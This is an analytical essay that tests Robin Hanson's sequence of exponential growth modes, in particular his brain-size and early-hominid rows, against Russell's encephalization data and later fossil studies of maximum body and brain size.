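# Animal brain size and early hominid numbers as earlier modes of exponential growth

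## The sequence of growth modes and its pre-human rows

A growth mode is a long period in which some quantity doubles at a roughly constant interval. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1998 that the human economy has passed through three of them, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, each growing far faster than the one before. He also extended the sequence back before humans, starting with the size of the largest animal brain, which he estimates doubled about every 34 million years from about 550 million years ago. He began the hunting mode two million years ago with the number of early hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line (recent papers say "hominins"). He argues that if the growth rate has jumped several times by similar factors, it may jump again, and he thinks machine intelligence is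 the most likely cause.

The brain-size and hominid modes cover all but about 10,000 of those 550 million years. They also have the least evidence of any part of the sequence.

### What the sequence measures

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same amount of time, called the doubling time (T). After time t, a starting amount Q₀ grows to Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T). In a sequence of growth modes, the speed-up factor is the doubling time of one mode divided by that of the next. The number of doublings is how many times the quantity doubled during a mode. Nine doublings multiply a quantity by 512, and sixteen multiply it by 65,536.

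For the human modes, the quantity is world product, the value of everything the world economy produces. Nobody recorded it in 5000 BC, so population serves as a proxy. The proxy relies on the economist Thomas Malthus's argument that where productivity rises slowly, people use the extra food to raise more children, and income per head returns to about subsistence. Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that economies worked this way for 95 per cent of the time since the invention of agriculture. With income per head roughly fixed, total output is proportional to population, and the two share a doubling time. The proxy fails only in the last century or two, when wealth began to grow faster than population.

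The economic historian Brad DeLong used this logic to build a series for world product back to one million BC. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000) took DeLong's preferred series, replaced its oldest population figures and extended it to two million BC. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, credits Hanson with being the first to look at output as well as population over such a long span. Hanson's unit is the number of humans living at subsistence income, so his world product figures for the early dates are population counts.

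The figures are rough for both the earliest and the most recent periods. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document to the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six long-run population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". DeLong and Hanson took their numbers back to 10,000 BC from one of the six. For the modern period, DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the rise in output per head since then by a further four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary, and published a second version without the adjustment for readers who disliked it. A factor of four is two doublings, and Hanson counts a little over nine for the whole industrial mode, so the adjustment matters to any comparison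 of how long the modes lasted.

### Hanson's table

Hanson's preferred model has three fitted modes, with brain growth listed above them. The speed-up factors below follow from his doubling times. He gives them as powers of two, with exponents of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up factor | Number of doublings | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | ? | "16" | ? |
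| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152 | 8.9 | ? |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The last column belongs to the formula that joins one mode to the next, which economists call a CES combination, for "constant elasticity of substitution": C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Here x is what the old mode alone would produce, y is what the new mode alone would produce, and the power a sets how abruptly the second takes over. At a = 1 the two simply add. As a rises, C approaches whichever is larger, so the switch is sudden; as a falls towards zero, the change spreads over a long period. (Hanson writes that a = 0 gives x times y. In fact the formula has no finite value there, and as a approaches zero the combined growth rate tends to the average of the two rates, not their sum.)

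Hanson gives the powers an economic interpretation. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting and the change was sharp. Industry and the older economy helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farm tools, so that change was slow. In his view, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside a large, slow economy, and overall growth speeds up once that sector has become big. The new mode could not start earlier because it needs a minimum scale, density or level of technology.

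The industry row gives a starting date twenty years after Hanson published it and a doubling time of 6.3 years, less than half the roughly 15 years the world economy was then taking to double. Both entries result from the very small CES power. Under the formula, the growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with equal weights on the crossover date. The model therefore has output doubling about every 12.5 years in 2020 and about every 14 years in 2000. The 6.3 years is an extrapolation to a rate the economy would approach later, and industry's speed-up factor of 144 depends on it. Dividing 909 years by the observed 15 gives a factor of about 61.

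Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits the same data almost as well as the CES model, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, and uses the same number of free parameters. The factors between its successive doubling times differ widely, at about 267, 15 and 4. Hanson prefers the CES model because the 58-year term has no natural meaning and seems only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. That is a fair reason, but it rests on interpretation, since the fits are nearly equal. He had better grounds for setting aside a single hyperbola, a curve whose growth accelerates continuously with no separate modes. His best-fitting hyperbola missed by 10 per cent on average and reached infinity in 2004.

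None of these errors affects the brain row. The world product series begins at two million BC, and the earliest mode fitted to it is the hunter mode. Hanson worked out the brain row's doubling time of 34 million years separately, from trends in body mass and relative brain size published by the palaeontologist Dale Russell, and set it beside the fitted rows as a "reference mode". Without it, the fitted rows would keep their doubling times, dates and numbers of doublings. The hunter row would lose only its speed-up factor of about 152, which is 34 million years divided by the hunters' doubling time of 224,000 years. Hanson put the brain row's 16 doublings in quotation marks and question marks in the columns he could not fill, and he warned that the row is not directly comparable with the others because brain growth is not obviously growth in world product. He included it because an economy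 of human-like creatures seems to have first needed "a land-based animal with hands and a human-sized brain".

The hunter row does come from the fit, but it is based on very little data. Only two of the 54 points in the series fall before 10,000 BC, and both are population estimates.

### How the early rows came and went

Hanson announced the idea in June 1998 in a short note to a mailing list, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998). He described a sequence of modes in world economic growth and expected the next to double the economy in anything from one month to four years. The sequence did not include animals. In March 2000 he posted the abstract of a revised paper in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), again without animals. He named three modes, hunting, farming and industry, and claimed a speed-up of over a hundred for "each of the last two modes", since the first had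 no earlier mode to be compared with.

Hanson introduced animal brain growth three weeks later, in an abstract posted in April under the heading *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). He wrote that every mode had outpaced the one before it more than a hundredfold, provided that brain growth counted as a mode. Including it gave the hunters a predecessor to be compared with and raised the number of steps between modes from two to three. Hanson added brain growth to the table in the May revision, but his confidence in it varied within that text. He wrote that the world "has so far seen four distinct growth modes", and then, in the conclusion, that brain growth "may be" the relevant earlier mode.

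In the December abstract of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) again named only the three human modes, and he now described each as having multiplied world product by a few hundred. He shortened the future doubling time from weeks, in the May abstract, to days, but he was more cautious about it, writing that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it.

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay for general readers, Hanson (2004) added another pre-human row, putting the expanding universe before animal brains as the slowest mode. He wrote that the distance between galaxies should double every ten billion years, which makes brain growth about three hundred times faster. The row is an odd addition because its doubling time is a prediction about an expansion that is only now becoming exponential. By Hanson's own count, the universe "has barely completed one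 doubling time", and a single doubling cannot show that doublings come at a constant interval. Even so, with the universe included, he described the changes in growth rate as "remarkably consistent", each mode being 150 to 300 times faster than the last. Industry falls within that range only if he uses the extrapolated doubling time of about six years, since the essay gives a factor of about sixty for the observed fifteen years.

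In the 2004 essay, Hanson also suggested that the rows are causally linked, with each mode beginning when the one before it reaches an "enabling scale". Humans could not grow through culture until animal brains were large enough, farming was not feasible until hunters were dense enough, and industry needed enough farmers. On this view, brain growth belongs in the sequence because it made the next mode possible, and the matching speed-up factor is extra evidence.

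Four years later, Hanson restated the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and was much more guarded about the oldest rows. He wrote that there "may well have been" two singularities before farming, but that our ability to identify them and weigh their relevance is "very speculative". He counted "perhaps five eras", so the next jump would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count". He also widened the range of speed-ups to between 60 and 250, taking the lower figure from industry's observed 15-year doubling time. This range excludes the speed-up of 300 that he had given in 2004 for the step from galaxies to brains. He projected the next mode's speed from the two most recent transitions alone, and used the 16 doublings of brain growth only as one way of guessing its date.

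The printed article opens with a stronger claim than Hanson made in the last draft he sent the magazine. In print, he says that he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and quoted the draft, in which the economy "may follow" a discontinuity "just as dramatic" as those two.

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later blog essay, summarises human history as three exponential modes and states, without the earlier hedges, that before humans animal brains grew exponentially, doubling about every thirty million years. Its sequence starts with the growth of genomes instead of the universe.

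### Five premises

Taken together, these texts contain an argument that Hanson never set out as a list. It needs five premises.

1. The largest animal brain grew at a steady exponential rate, doubling about every 34 million years from about 550 million years ago until the first hominids with large brains.
2. Hominid numbers also grew at a steady exponential rate, doubling about every 224,000 years from about two million years ago until farming.
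3. Brain size and hominid numbers can stand in one series with world product, so that dividing the doubling time of one by the doubling time of another tells us something.
4. The steps between modes are alike, in the speed-up factor and in how many doublings each mode runs through before the next takes over.
5. The next step will resemble the earlier ones.

An error in the second premise would affect two of the three speed-up factors, because both depend on the hunters' doubling time. Suppose hominid numbers doubled every 112,000 years, half of Hanson's figure. The step from brains to hunters would then be about 304 and the step from hunters to farmers about 123. The product of the two would stay at roughly 37,400, because it equals the doubling time for brains (34 million years) divided by the one for farmers (909 years). The hominid estimate affects only how that total is split between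 the two steps.

The third premise is easy to accept without noticing. Doubling times are all measured in years, whatever is doubling, so one can always be divided by another. The resulting factor of about 150 is a discovery only if the growth of brains was the same kind of process as the growth of economies, or at least the process that started the later ones, even though it looks like a discovery beside the other factors of 246 and 144.

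Hanson's May 2000 text states the fifth premise in statistical form. He assumes that the speed-up factor and the number of doublings are drawn afresh at each transition from fixed distributions, and he treats the past values as a sample of possible next values. Human history alone supplies two values of the speed-up factor, and the brain row adds a third.

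## How the 34-million-year doubling of the largest brain was calculated

Hanson calculated his figure for brain growth from two rates he credits to Dale Russell of the National Museums of Canada. The mass of the largest animal alive doubled roughly every 70 million years after the Cambrian explosion, about 550 million years ago, when animals first became common in the fossil record. Brain size, adjusted for body size, doubled roughly every 50 million years.

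The allowance is needed because large animals have large brains whatever they do with them. Across species, brain mass rises more slowly than body mass, roughly as its two-thirds power:

E = k × P^(2/3)

Here E is the mass of the brain, P is the mass of the body, and k measures encephalization, the size of the brain relative to that expected for an animal of that body size. If body mass grows eightfold and k stays the same, brain mass grows fourfold. If k doubles and body mass stays the same, brain mass doubles.

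The formula multiplies k by a power of P, so the brain's growth rate is the growth rate of k plus two-thirds that of P. Encephalization contributes 1/50, or 0.0200, doublings per million years. Body mass grows at 1/70, or 0.0143, doublings per million years, and two-thirds of that is 0.0095. The sum is 0.0295 doublings per million years, or one doubling every 34 million years. Over 550 million years that makes about 16 doublings, which multiplies the size of the largest brain by about 77,000.

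The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation multiplies each period's highest encephalization by that period's greatest body mass, and the two usually belonged to different animals.

### Two records held by different animals

No brain can be larger than that product, and the largest brain equals it only when the same species is both the most encephalized and the heaviest. Today humans are the most encephalized and whales are the heaviest. A typical human has a 1.35 kg brain and a 65 kg body. A 100-tonne whale is about 1,540 times heavier, and 1,540 to the two-thirds power is about 133, so a whale as encephalized as a human would have a brain of about 180 kg. The largest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh roughly 8 kg. Hanson's method therefore overestimates the present maximum by a factor of about 22, or four and a half doublings.

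The overshoot would leave the growth rate unchanged if it had been the same factor in the Cambrian, but it was probably smaller then. Early animals all had small brains for their body size, so the species with the highest relative brain size cannot have been far ahead of the heaviest species on that measure. If the gap was negligible, four and a half of Hanson's 16 doublings come from the method alone. That leaves fewer than 12 doublings, or one every 47 million years.

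The rate for body mass has an error in the opposite direction. At 70 million years per doubling, maximum body mass would double 7.9 times in 550 million years, growing by a factor of only about 230. Dividing a 100-tonne whale by 230 gives a Cambrian animal of about 430 kg, far heavier than any known from the period, whose large predators weighed a few kilograms at most. If the largest Cambrian animal weighed between 1 and 10 kg, the maximum must have doubled every 33 to 41 million years to reach 100 tonnes. The 70-million-year figure may still be a fair slope for a line fitted through scattered records, since such a line need not pass through its end points, but then it cannot be used to count doublings from the Cambrian to the present.

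Comparing the two ends of the record gives a rough check on the doubling time. On a scale that Russell published in 1981, humans are about 354 times as encephalized as worms and insects. An animal at the worm's level would have had a brain of about 0.24 g at a body mass of 1 kg, and about 1.1 g at 10 kg. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the small living invertebrates that were measured, so they are accurate to within a factor of a few at best. Growth from a brain of 0.24 to 1.1 g to one of 8 kg takes between 13 and 15 doublings, or one every 37 to 43 million years.

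So the two errors largely cancel, and 34 million years is a fair average. With the corrected range, the speed-up from brains to hunters would be between about 163 and 191, compared with 152 from Hanson's figures. The result is not very sensitive to errors in brain size, because getting the Cambrian brain wrong by a factor of two changes the total number of doublings by only one.

But any quantity that ends larger than it began has an average doubling time. Hanson's argument depends on the doublings having come at roughly equal intervals, and checking that requires brain sizes from between the end points.

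### Russell's table of record holders

Russell presented his data in a chapter of NASA's *Life in the Universe* (1981), the proceedings of a June 1979 conference at Ames Research Center. He was writing for people working on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and wanted to know which planetary conditions would favour intelligent animals. His interest had begun with a small, 75-million-year-old dinosaur from Alberta whose cerebral hemispheres were as large for its body as those of some living mammals.

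Russell measured encephalization with the constant k in the formula above. He counted an animal with twice as much brain left over after meeting the body's needs as twice as encephalized and, for the chapter's purposes, twice as intelligent. Earlier authors had compared animals with the average lower mammal, but he used lower invertebrates such as annelid worms as his unit and called the result the encephalization level.

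His table has fifteen entries, each the highest level known for its date. It starts with insects, annelids and primitive molluscs at 700 million years ago, followed by early jawed fishes at 400 million, a mammal-like reptile at 225 million and a primitive mammal at 150 million. The Alberta dinosaur's genus, *Stenonychosaurus*, has the highest level at 75 million years. After it come an archaic primate, an early hoofed mammal and several later primates, ending with four hominids. These animals do not form a line of descent, because the highest level shifts back and forth between branches that had separated long before. The highest level can rise just because animals become more varied.

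The doubling times below follow from the levels and dates in Russell's table.

| Period (million years ago) | Encephalization level | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 to 35 | 1 to 40 | 5.3 | 125 million years |
| 35 to 5 | 40 to 136 | 1.8 | 17 million years |
| 5 to 0.25 | 136 to 354 | 1.4 | 3.4 million years |
| Whole table | 1 to 354 | 8.5 | 83 million years |

The rate rises more than thirtyfold from the top row to the third. If the level had doubled steadily every 83 million years, it would have been about 265 by 35 million years ago, but Russell's figure for that time is 40. Other rates in his chapter also suggest that growth sped up. The average level doubled over the last 45 million years in mammals, and over the last two million in the human family.

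The early part of the table also has little data, with only one entry, the jawed fishes, between the Cambrian and 225 million years ago, which is more than half of Hanson's 550 million years. The starting level of 1 comes from living invertebrates, weighed for a catalogue published in 1940, and Russell assigned it to the date when their kind of animal first appeared. He conceded that one could question comparisons across such different animals, although he thought it helped that backboned animals had held the record for about 500 million years. He also warned that his remarks had "a large speculative component".

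### A straight line on a logarithmic time axis

Russell drew two trends through these points, one older and one younger, and placed the change between them about 230 million years ago, close to the mass extinction at the end of the Permian. He then extended each trend beyond its own period and calculated that, at the older rate, animals would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. At the younger rate, they would have needed 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, to get from the level of primitive animals to the human one.

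The second result looks impossible given Russell's own table, in which the level more than doubles in the last five million years. Going from 1 to 354 in 20 billion years takes 8.5 doublings, or one every 2.4 billion years. At that pace, the level would have risen by about 7 per cent since the Permian.

The explanation is the graph. Russell plotted his data "on logarithmic coordinates", and the time axis was logarithmic as well as the vertical one. On such an axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios of time, so the stretch from 700 to 70 million years ago takes up as much room as the stretch from 7 million to 700,000. A straight line there does not mean exponential growth. It means a power law:

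L = (T/t)^b

where L is the encephalization level, t is the time before the present, T is the date at which the line starts from a level of 1, and b is its slope.

His two extrapolations give the slopes. For the younger line, T is 20 billion years and L reaches 354 at 250,000 years ago, so b is about 0.52. This line stays within a factor of two of the levels he lists for the last 35 million years. For the older line, T is 700 million years and L reaches 354 at 60 million years ago, so b is about 2.4. The two lines cross at about 275 million years ago, reasonably near the 230 million Russell gives. No line fits the levels on an ordinary time axis. Steady doubling from 1 at 700 million years ago to 354 at 60 million would put the level at about 74 when the Permian ended, nearly twice the record he lists for 35 million years ago.

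Under the younger line, the level doubles whenever the time before the present shrinks by a factor of about 3.8. One doubling takes about 170 million years, from 230 million to 61 million years ago, and another takes 2.8 million years, from 3.8 million to one million years ago. The doubling time is proportional to the time left before the present, so it falls continuously and has no fixed value such as 34 million years.

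The curve also depends on where one puts the zero. The formula gives an infinite level at t = 0, so the steep final rise always comes just before the date the author has chosen as the present. Russell faced this problem when he projected the trend 900,000 years ahead. A logarithmic axis that counts back from today can't show future dates, so he added 900,000 years to every date in his table and extended the same curve to the new zero. The extended curve predicted that our descendants would have brains about three times the present volume. Hanson had a milder version of the problem when he plotted world product against the number of years before 2050, a date he called somewhat arbitrary. He drew a second graph, of growth rates against output, partly to avoid choosing a date.

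The axis also changes what Russell's slowdown means. On the two lines, the level at the break is somewhere between 10 and 14. Measured in ordinary years, the level doubled about every 120 to 140 million years before the break and about every 45 to 50 million years after it. The younger line starts more slowly than the older one ended, which is the drop Russell saw, but over its whole length it rises faster than the older line.

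Russell proposed, "for the purpose of stimulating discussion", that the drop came from the spread of life on land, which held back nutrients that would otherwise have washed into the sea. The drop may instead reflect a change in the kind of animal being compared. He notes that the older points come from marine animals, and the later record holders lived on land, so the break falls about where the data switch from one to the other.

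The acceleration matters more to Hanson's sequence than the break does. Russell's 1981 figures for brains are closer to the ever-accelerating kind of curve that Hanson rejected for world product, and if the doubling time kept falling, there is no obvious value to divide by the hunters' doubling time of 224,000 years. Adding Hanson's rate for body mass to the rate in Russell's table for 35 to 5 million years ago gives a brain doubling time of 15 million years and a speed-up of about 65. Using the rate for the last five million years instead gives a speed-up of about 15, though the growth of hominid brains could also be treated as a separate mode. The factor of 152 depends on averaging over the whole 550 million years.

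### Drake's steady march

A much simpler version of Russell's finding was circulating within two years of the conference. In a magazine article, *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth*, the astronomer Frank Drake (1981) reported that Russell had found encephalization increasing at a "remarkably uniform, steady rate" for at least half a billion years. Drake wrote that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals had their ups and downs, while the level of intelligence kept advancing "like a well-trained army".

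The answer mattered to Drake because the Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, including the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves. According to the physiologist Jean-Pierre Rospars, several leading evolutionary biologists have held that the probability of intelligent life elsewhere is vanishingly small. A steady rise in the largest brain size on Earth, through every change in which animals were dominant, would be evidence against that view. Drake concluded that we can expect to find intelligence wherever the starting conditions and the time have been sufficient.

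Russell had concluded nearly the opposite. His rate changed midway through Drake's half-billion years, and he believed that humanlike intelligence could not have evolved on Earth without the faster early period. He thought the origin of life was much more likely than the origin of higher intelligence.

Drake does not name the work he was summarising, so we can only guess where the steady rate came from. Russell wrote that the increase leading to humans agreed with a trend more than 200 million years old, and his graph shows that trend as a straight line. A reader who mistook the time axis for a linear one would see a constant rate of growth.

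### The rates credited to Russell's 1983 paper

Hanson credits both his rates to Russell's 1983 paper in *Advances in Space Research*, *Exponential Evolution: Implications for Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*, rather than to the 1981 chapter. The 1983 title indicates an exponential curve instead of the chapter's power law, and the rate for encephalization is hard to reconcile with the earlier table.

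At 50 million years per doubling, encephalization doubles 11 times in 550 million years and grows about 2,050-fold. In Russell's 1981 table, it grows only 354-fold in 700 million years. Projecting Hanson's rate back from the human level of 354 gives the most encephalized Cambrian animal a level of 0.17, about a sixth of what Russell gave worms. So either Russell had revised the scale by 1983, with new species or a lower starting point, or the 50-million-year rate describes a shorter period than the one Hanson applied it to.

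Two pieces of evidence favour the shorter period, though neither is conclusive. First, it matches the 1981 curve, which doubles on average every 45 to 50 million years after the break at 230 million years ago and far more slowly before it. The second is Hanson's earlier use of Russell's 1983 paper. In a 1997 mailing-list message, he quoted a passage from his essay on the "great filter", his term for whatever makes advanced life rare in the universe. The passage cited the paper, along with a book by the brain researcher Harry Jerison, for the claim that brain size relative to body size had been increasing "somewhat steadily" in mammals and birds since the mass extinction of 65 million years ago. By 2000 he was citing the same paper for roughly exponential growth in all animals since the Cambrian, a period more than eight times as long. A paper can support both claims, but the narrower one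 covers the part of the record with the best fossils.

The choice has a fairly small effect on the average doubling time. If encephalization grew 354-fold over Hanson's 550 million years, it doubled every 65 million years. Combined with his growth rate for body mass, this gives a doubling time of 40 million years for the brain, or 14 doublings instead of 16. The choice matters far more to the claim of steady growth, because a rate measured on mammals and birds is not evidence of how fast brains grew in the 300 million years before either existed.

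## Whether the fossil record shows steady exponential growth

Russell had data on fifteen animals. Palaeontologists have since compiled the sizes of thousands of extinct species and scanned casts of many fossil braincases. There are now enough data between the Cambrian and the present to check whether the doublings came at regular intervals.

### Largest bodies

Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009), in *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, estimated the volumes of the largest known fossil organisms from each geological period by treating them as simple solids such as cones. Their list has only 93 entries, but each is more informative than an ordinary measurement. For example, experts agree on which ammonite is the largest ever collected, so the thousands of others must be smaller.

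The maximum size of organisms rose by about 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in 3.5 billion years, and about three-quarters of the rise came in two bursts. The first was a roughly millionfold jump around 1.9 billion years ago, when the first fossils of organisms with cell nuclei appear. The maximum hardly changed for about the next billion years, then rose nearly another millionfold between 600 and 450 million years ago, as many-celled organisms became large. That burst ended with giant shelled relatives of the squid in the Ordovician period. Since then the maximum has risen by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, even counting dinosaurs and whales.

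Hanson's brain mode begins 550 million years ago, partway through the later burst. During that burst, the largest body size grew by six orders of magnitude in 150 million years, which is about 20 doublings, or one every 7.5 million years. In the 450 million years since, it has grown by one and a half orders of magnitude, which is five doublings, or one every 90 million years. The growth rate fell about twelvefold, so Hanson's figure of 70 million years does not describe both periods.

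Payne and colleagues think gaps in the fossil record are unlikely to shift any maximum by more than one or two orders of magnitude. That error is small compared with a rise of 16 orders, but as large as the whole rise since the Ordovician. The figure of 90 million years is therefore rough, but the slowdown is too large for sampling error to explain.

Both bursts coincided with or slightly followed rises in atmospheric oxygen. The oldest definite multicellular organism whose cells had nuclei, a red alga, lived about 600 million years before the later burst began. The researchers conclude that organisms could grow large only once the environment allowed it. *Episodic body size variations of early Paleozoic trilobites* similarly links changes in the size of trilobites, an extinct group of marine arthropods, to changes in ocean chemistry.

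Heim, Payne and colleagues assembled a much larger data set for *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015). Cope's rule is the idea that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. The team measured 17,208 genera spanning 542 million years, many from illustrations in a 50-volume reference work on fossil invertebrates. According to Stanford Bio-X, that is nearly 75 per cent of all marine genera in the fossil record. Maximum body volume rose more than 100,000-fold and the mean 150-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten.

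The table converts these results into doubling times.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest organism (Payne and colleagues) | 600 to 450 million years ago | about 1,000,000-fold | 20 | 7.5 million years |
| Largest animal (Payne and colleagues) | 450 million years ago to now | about 32-fold | 5 | 90 million years |
| Largest marine animal (Heim and colleagues) | 542 million years ago to now | over 100,000-fold | over 16.6 | under 33 million years |
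| Mean marine genus (Heim and colleagues) | 542 million years ago to now | 150-fold | 7.2 | 75 million years |

The maximum size of marine animals doubled, on average over the whole period, about twice as fast as Hanson assumed for body mass, but most of the growth came in the first fifth of the period.

Smith and colleagues, in *The evolution of maximum body size of terrestrial mammals* (2010), traced the largest members of each land mammal order through short divisions of geological time. Maximum body size rose almost exponentially after the dinosaurs died out, then levelled off on every continent about 40 million years ago and has stayed roughly constant since. The growth rate and the eventual maximum were similar across continents, orders and diets. This rise resembles a growth mode more than any other part of the body-size record does, but it lasted only about 26 million years, less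 than one doubling time of Hanson's brain mode.

At sea, maximum body size kept rising. The blue whale is about twice as large as the largest sauropod, one of the long-necked dinosaurs, according to *How Large Should Whales Be?*. The two animals lived at least 66 million years apart, and the maximum collapsed and recovered in between. A single doubling over that time would otherwise fit Hanson's rate for body mass.

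### Largest brains

The two-thirds rule that Russell and Hanson used for brain and body mass is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared 1,504 mammal species and found that the line bends. Brain mass rises about 44 per cent less with body mass among the largest mammals than among the smallest. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the comparison to 4,679 species in seven classes of animals and found a similar bend almost everywhere.

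The bend makes little difference to Hanson's average. If the power among very large animals were 0.4 instead of two-thirds, his doubling time would rise from 34 to 39 million years. The uneven pace of change is a bigger problem. After allowing for the bend, Venditti and colleagues found that the speed at which relative brain size evolved varied widely across the mammal family tree. The branch leading to humans changed 23 times faster than the background rate for mammals, and bats changed about 2.5 times more slowly.

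Other analyses, which include fossils and fit separate straight lines to different groups of mammals, place most changes in brain size after either the mass extinction 66 million years ago or a change in climate between 33 and 23 million years ago. Many of these shifts came mainly from changes in body size. Venditti and colleagues argue that a single curve makes the separate lines unnecessary, but they also find bursts of change, so neither approach supports a constant rate.

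Biologists also disagree about whether mammals' brains lagged behind their bodies when mammals took over from the dinosaurs. The fossil measurements in *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025) suggest that they did. The paper covers 172 brains and endocasts (casts of the inside of the braincase), 129 of them from fossils. *Arctocyon*, a mammal that lived 58 million years ago, weighed about 16 kg and had a brain of about 7 g, whereas a 15 kg coyote has a brain of about 98 g. The neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammal brain, grew from about 20 per cent of the brain's cortical surface 60 million years ago to an average of 50 per cent today.

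Venditti and colleagues attribute the apparent lag to the bend, since larger animals should have smaller brains than a straight line predicts. That may explain much of the pattern among living species, but it can't explain the difference between *Arctocyon* and the coyote, which weigh about the same.

The same fossils provide direct evidence about the quantity in Hanson's table, the absolute size of the largest brain. The table below lists some of the largest brains that Jerison and colleagues measured, with the living sperm whale added.

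| Animal | Million years ago | Brain | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coryphodon*, a heavy plant-eater | 52 | 91 g | |
| *Amynodon*, a relative of rhinoceroses | 46 | 181 g | 6 million years |
| *Dorudon*, an early whale | 40 | 460 g | 4.5 million years |
| *Arsinoitherium*, a horned plant-eater | 33 | 927 g | 7 million years |
| *Aulophyseter*, an extinct sperm whale | 16 | 2,246 g | 13 million years |
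| Living sperm whale | 0 | about 8,000 g | 9 million years |

Brain size doubled about 6.5 times in the 52 million years from *Coryphodon* to the living sperm whale, or about once every eight million years. If the largest brain had grown to its present size by doubling every 34 million years, it would have weighed about 2.8 kg in *Coryphodon*'s time, some thirty times as much as *Coryphodon*'s brain.

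These are specimens that museums happened to own, so each is a lower limit for its date. Jerison died while the paper was in review, and his co-authors warn that they kept his older statistical methods and could not trace the sources of some of his body masses. Neither problem affects the brain volumes much, because he measured most of them directly from the casts.

The more serious difficulty is that the table starts after the dinosaurs had gone, and mammals may have been regaining brain sizes that dinosaurs had already reached. If some dinosaur had a 500 g brain 66 million years ago, which is a generous assumption, the largest brain has doubled four times since, or once every 16.5 million years. Before that, starting from a Cambrian brain of between 0.24 and 1.1 g, it would have doubled every 44 to 55 million years. Even on this assumption, the largest brain grew about three times faster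 in the later period.

Maximum body size grew quickly and then slowed down, while maximum brain size seems to have grown slowly and then sped up. The average doubling time of 34 million years roughly fits the period as a whole but not most parts of it.

### Passive and driven trends

The largest body mass among many lineages can rise even if lineages don't tend to grow. Suppose 1,024 lineages all start at one gram, and every ten million years each either doubles or halves its mass, with equal chances. After 100 million years, about one lineage will have doubled all ten times, so the largest will weigh about a kilogram. After 400 million years, the largest will weigh about a tonne. The typical lineage will still weigh a gram at both times, because its doublings and halvings cancel out.

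This is a passive trend, in which the maximum rises because variety increases. In a driven trend, the lineages themselves tend to grow. If each lineage has a 60 per cent chance of doubling at every step, the typical one reaches 4 g after 100 million years and 256 g after 400 million.

The passive maximum in this example does not grow exponentially. It doubles ten times in the first 100 million years, but it needs another 300 million to double ten more times. Random steps partly cancel, so the spread of the lineages on a logarithmic scale grows only as the square root of time. For a large number of lineages N, the number of doublings that separates the largest from the typical lineage after time t is roughly

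M = σ√(2t ln N)

where σ measures how much a lineage varies per unit of time. With N fixed, M grows as the square root of t, and the doubling time keeps lengthening. But if the number of lineages itself grows exponentially, ln N rises in proportion to t and M does too. The largest animal then doubles at a constant interval although no lineage favours growth. Even a perfectly steady exponential rise in the maximum would therefore not prove that animals were evolving towards larger brains.

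A rising average would not prove it either, because there is a limit to how small an animal can be. If no lineage in the example can shrink below one gram, a lineage at that size can only double. After 400 million years the typical lineage will weigh about 16 g, purely because of this minimum. The better test is whether descendants tend to be larger than their ancestors in lineages well above the minimum size.

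Payne and colleagues compared their record with the simplest passive model, which predicts fast early growth that gradually slows. They concluded that a single such process cannot account for the maximum size of all life, because of the two late bursts. For marine animals, Heim's team compared the record with simulations of unbiased drift, drift with a minimum size, and a bias towards larger descendants, and the last fitted best. But most of the increase came from some classes of animals producing more new genera than others, which *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* distinguishes from widespread selection for larger size within populations. If large-bodied classes multiply faster, the average size rises even if no lineage grows.

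*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that this data set leaves out many of the microscopic animals that live between grains of sediment, because they are rarely found as fossils. Their absence doesn't affect the maximum, but it makes the mean and the minimum less reliable, and the test for a bias relies on both.

Studies of single groups conflict on whether body size tends to increase over time. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* cites studies that found a trend toward larger bodies in fossil mammals of North America, dinosaurs and early brachiopods (a group of shellfish), and others that found none in island lizards, some freshwater fish or insects. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage-specific specializations* reports no trend in turtles and considers such trends rare in vertebrates, apart from mammals and the flying reptiles called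 pterosaurs. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* takes the intermediate view that body sizes became more varied over time, but physical and biological constraints made the overall path of evolution likely.

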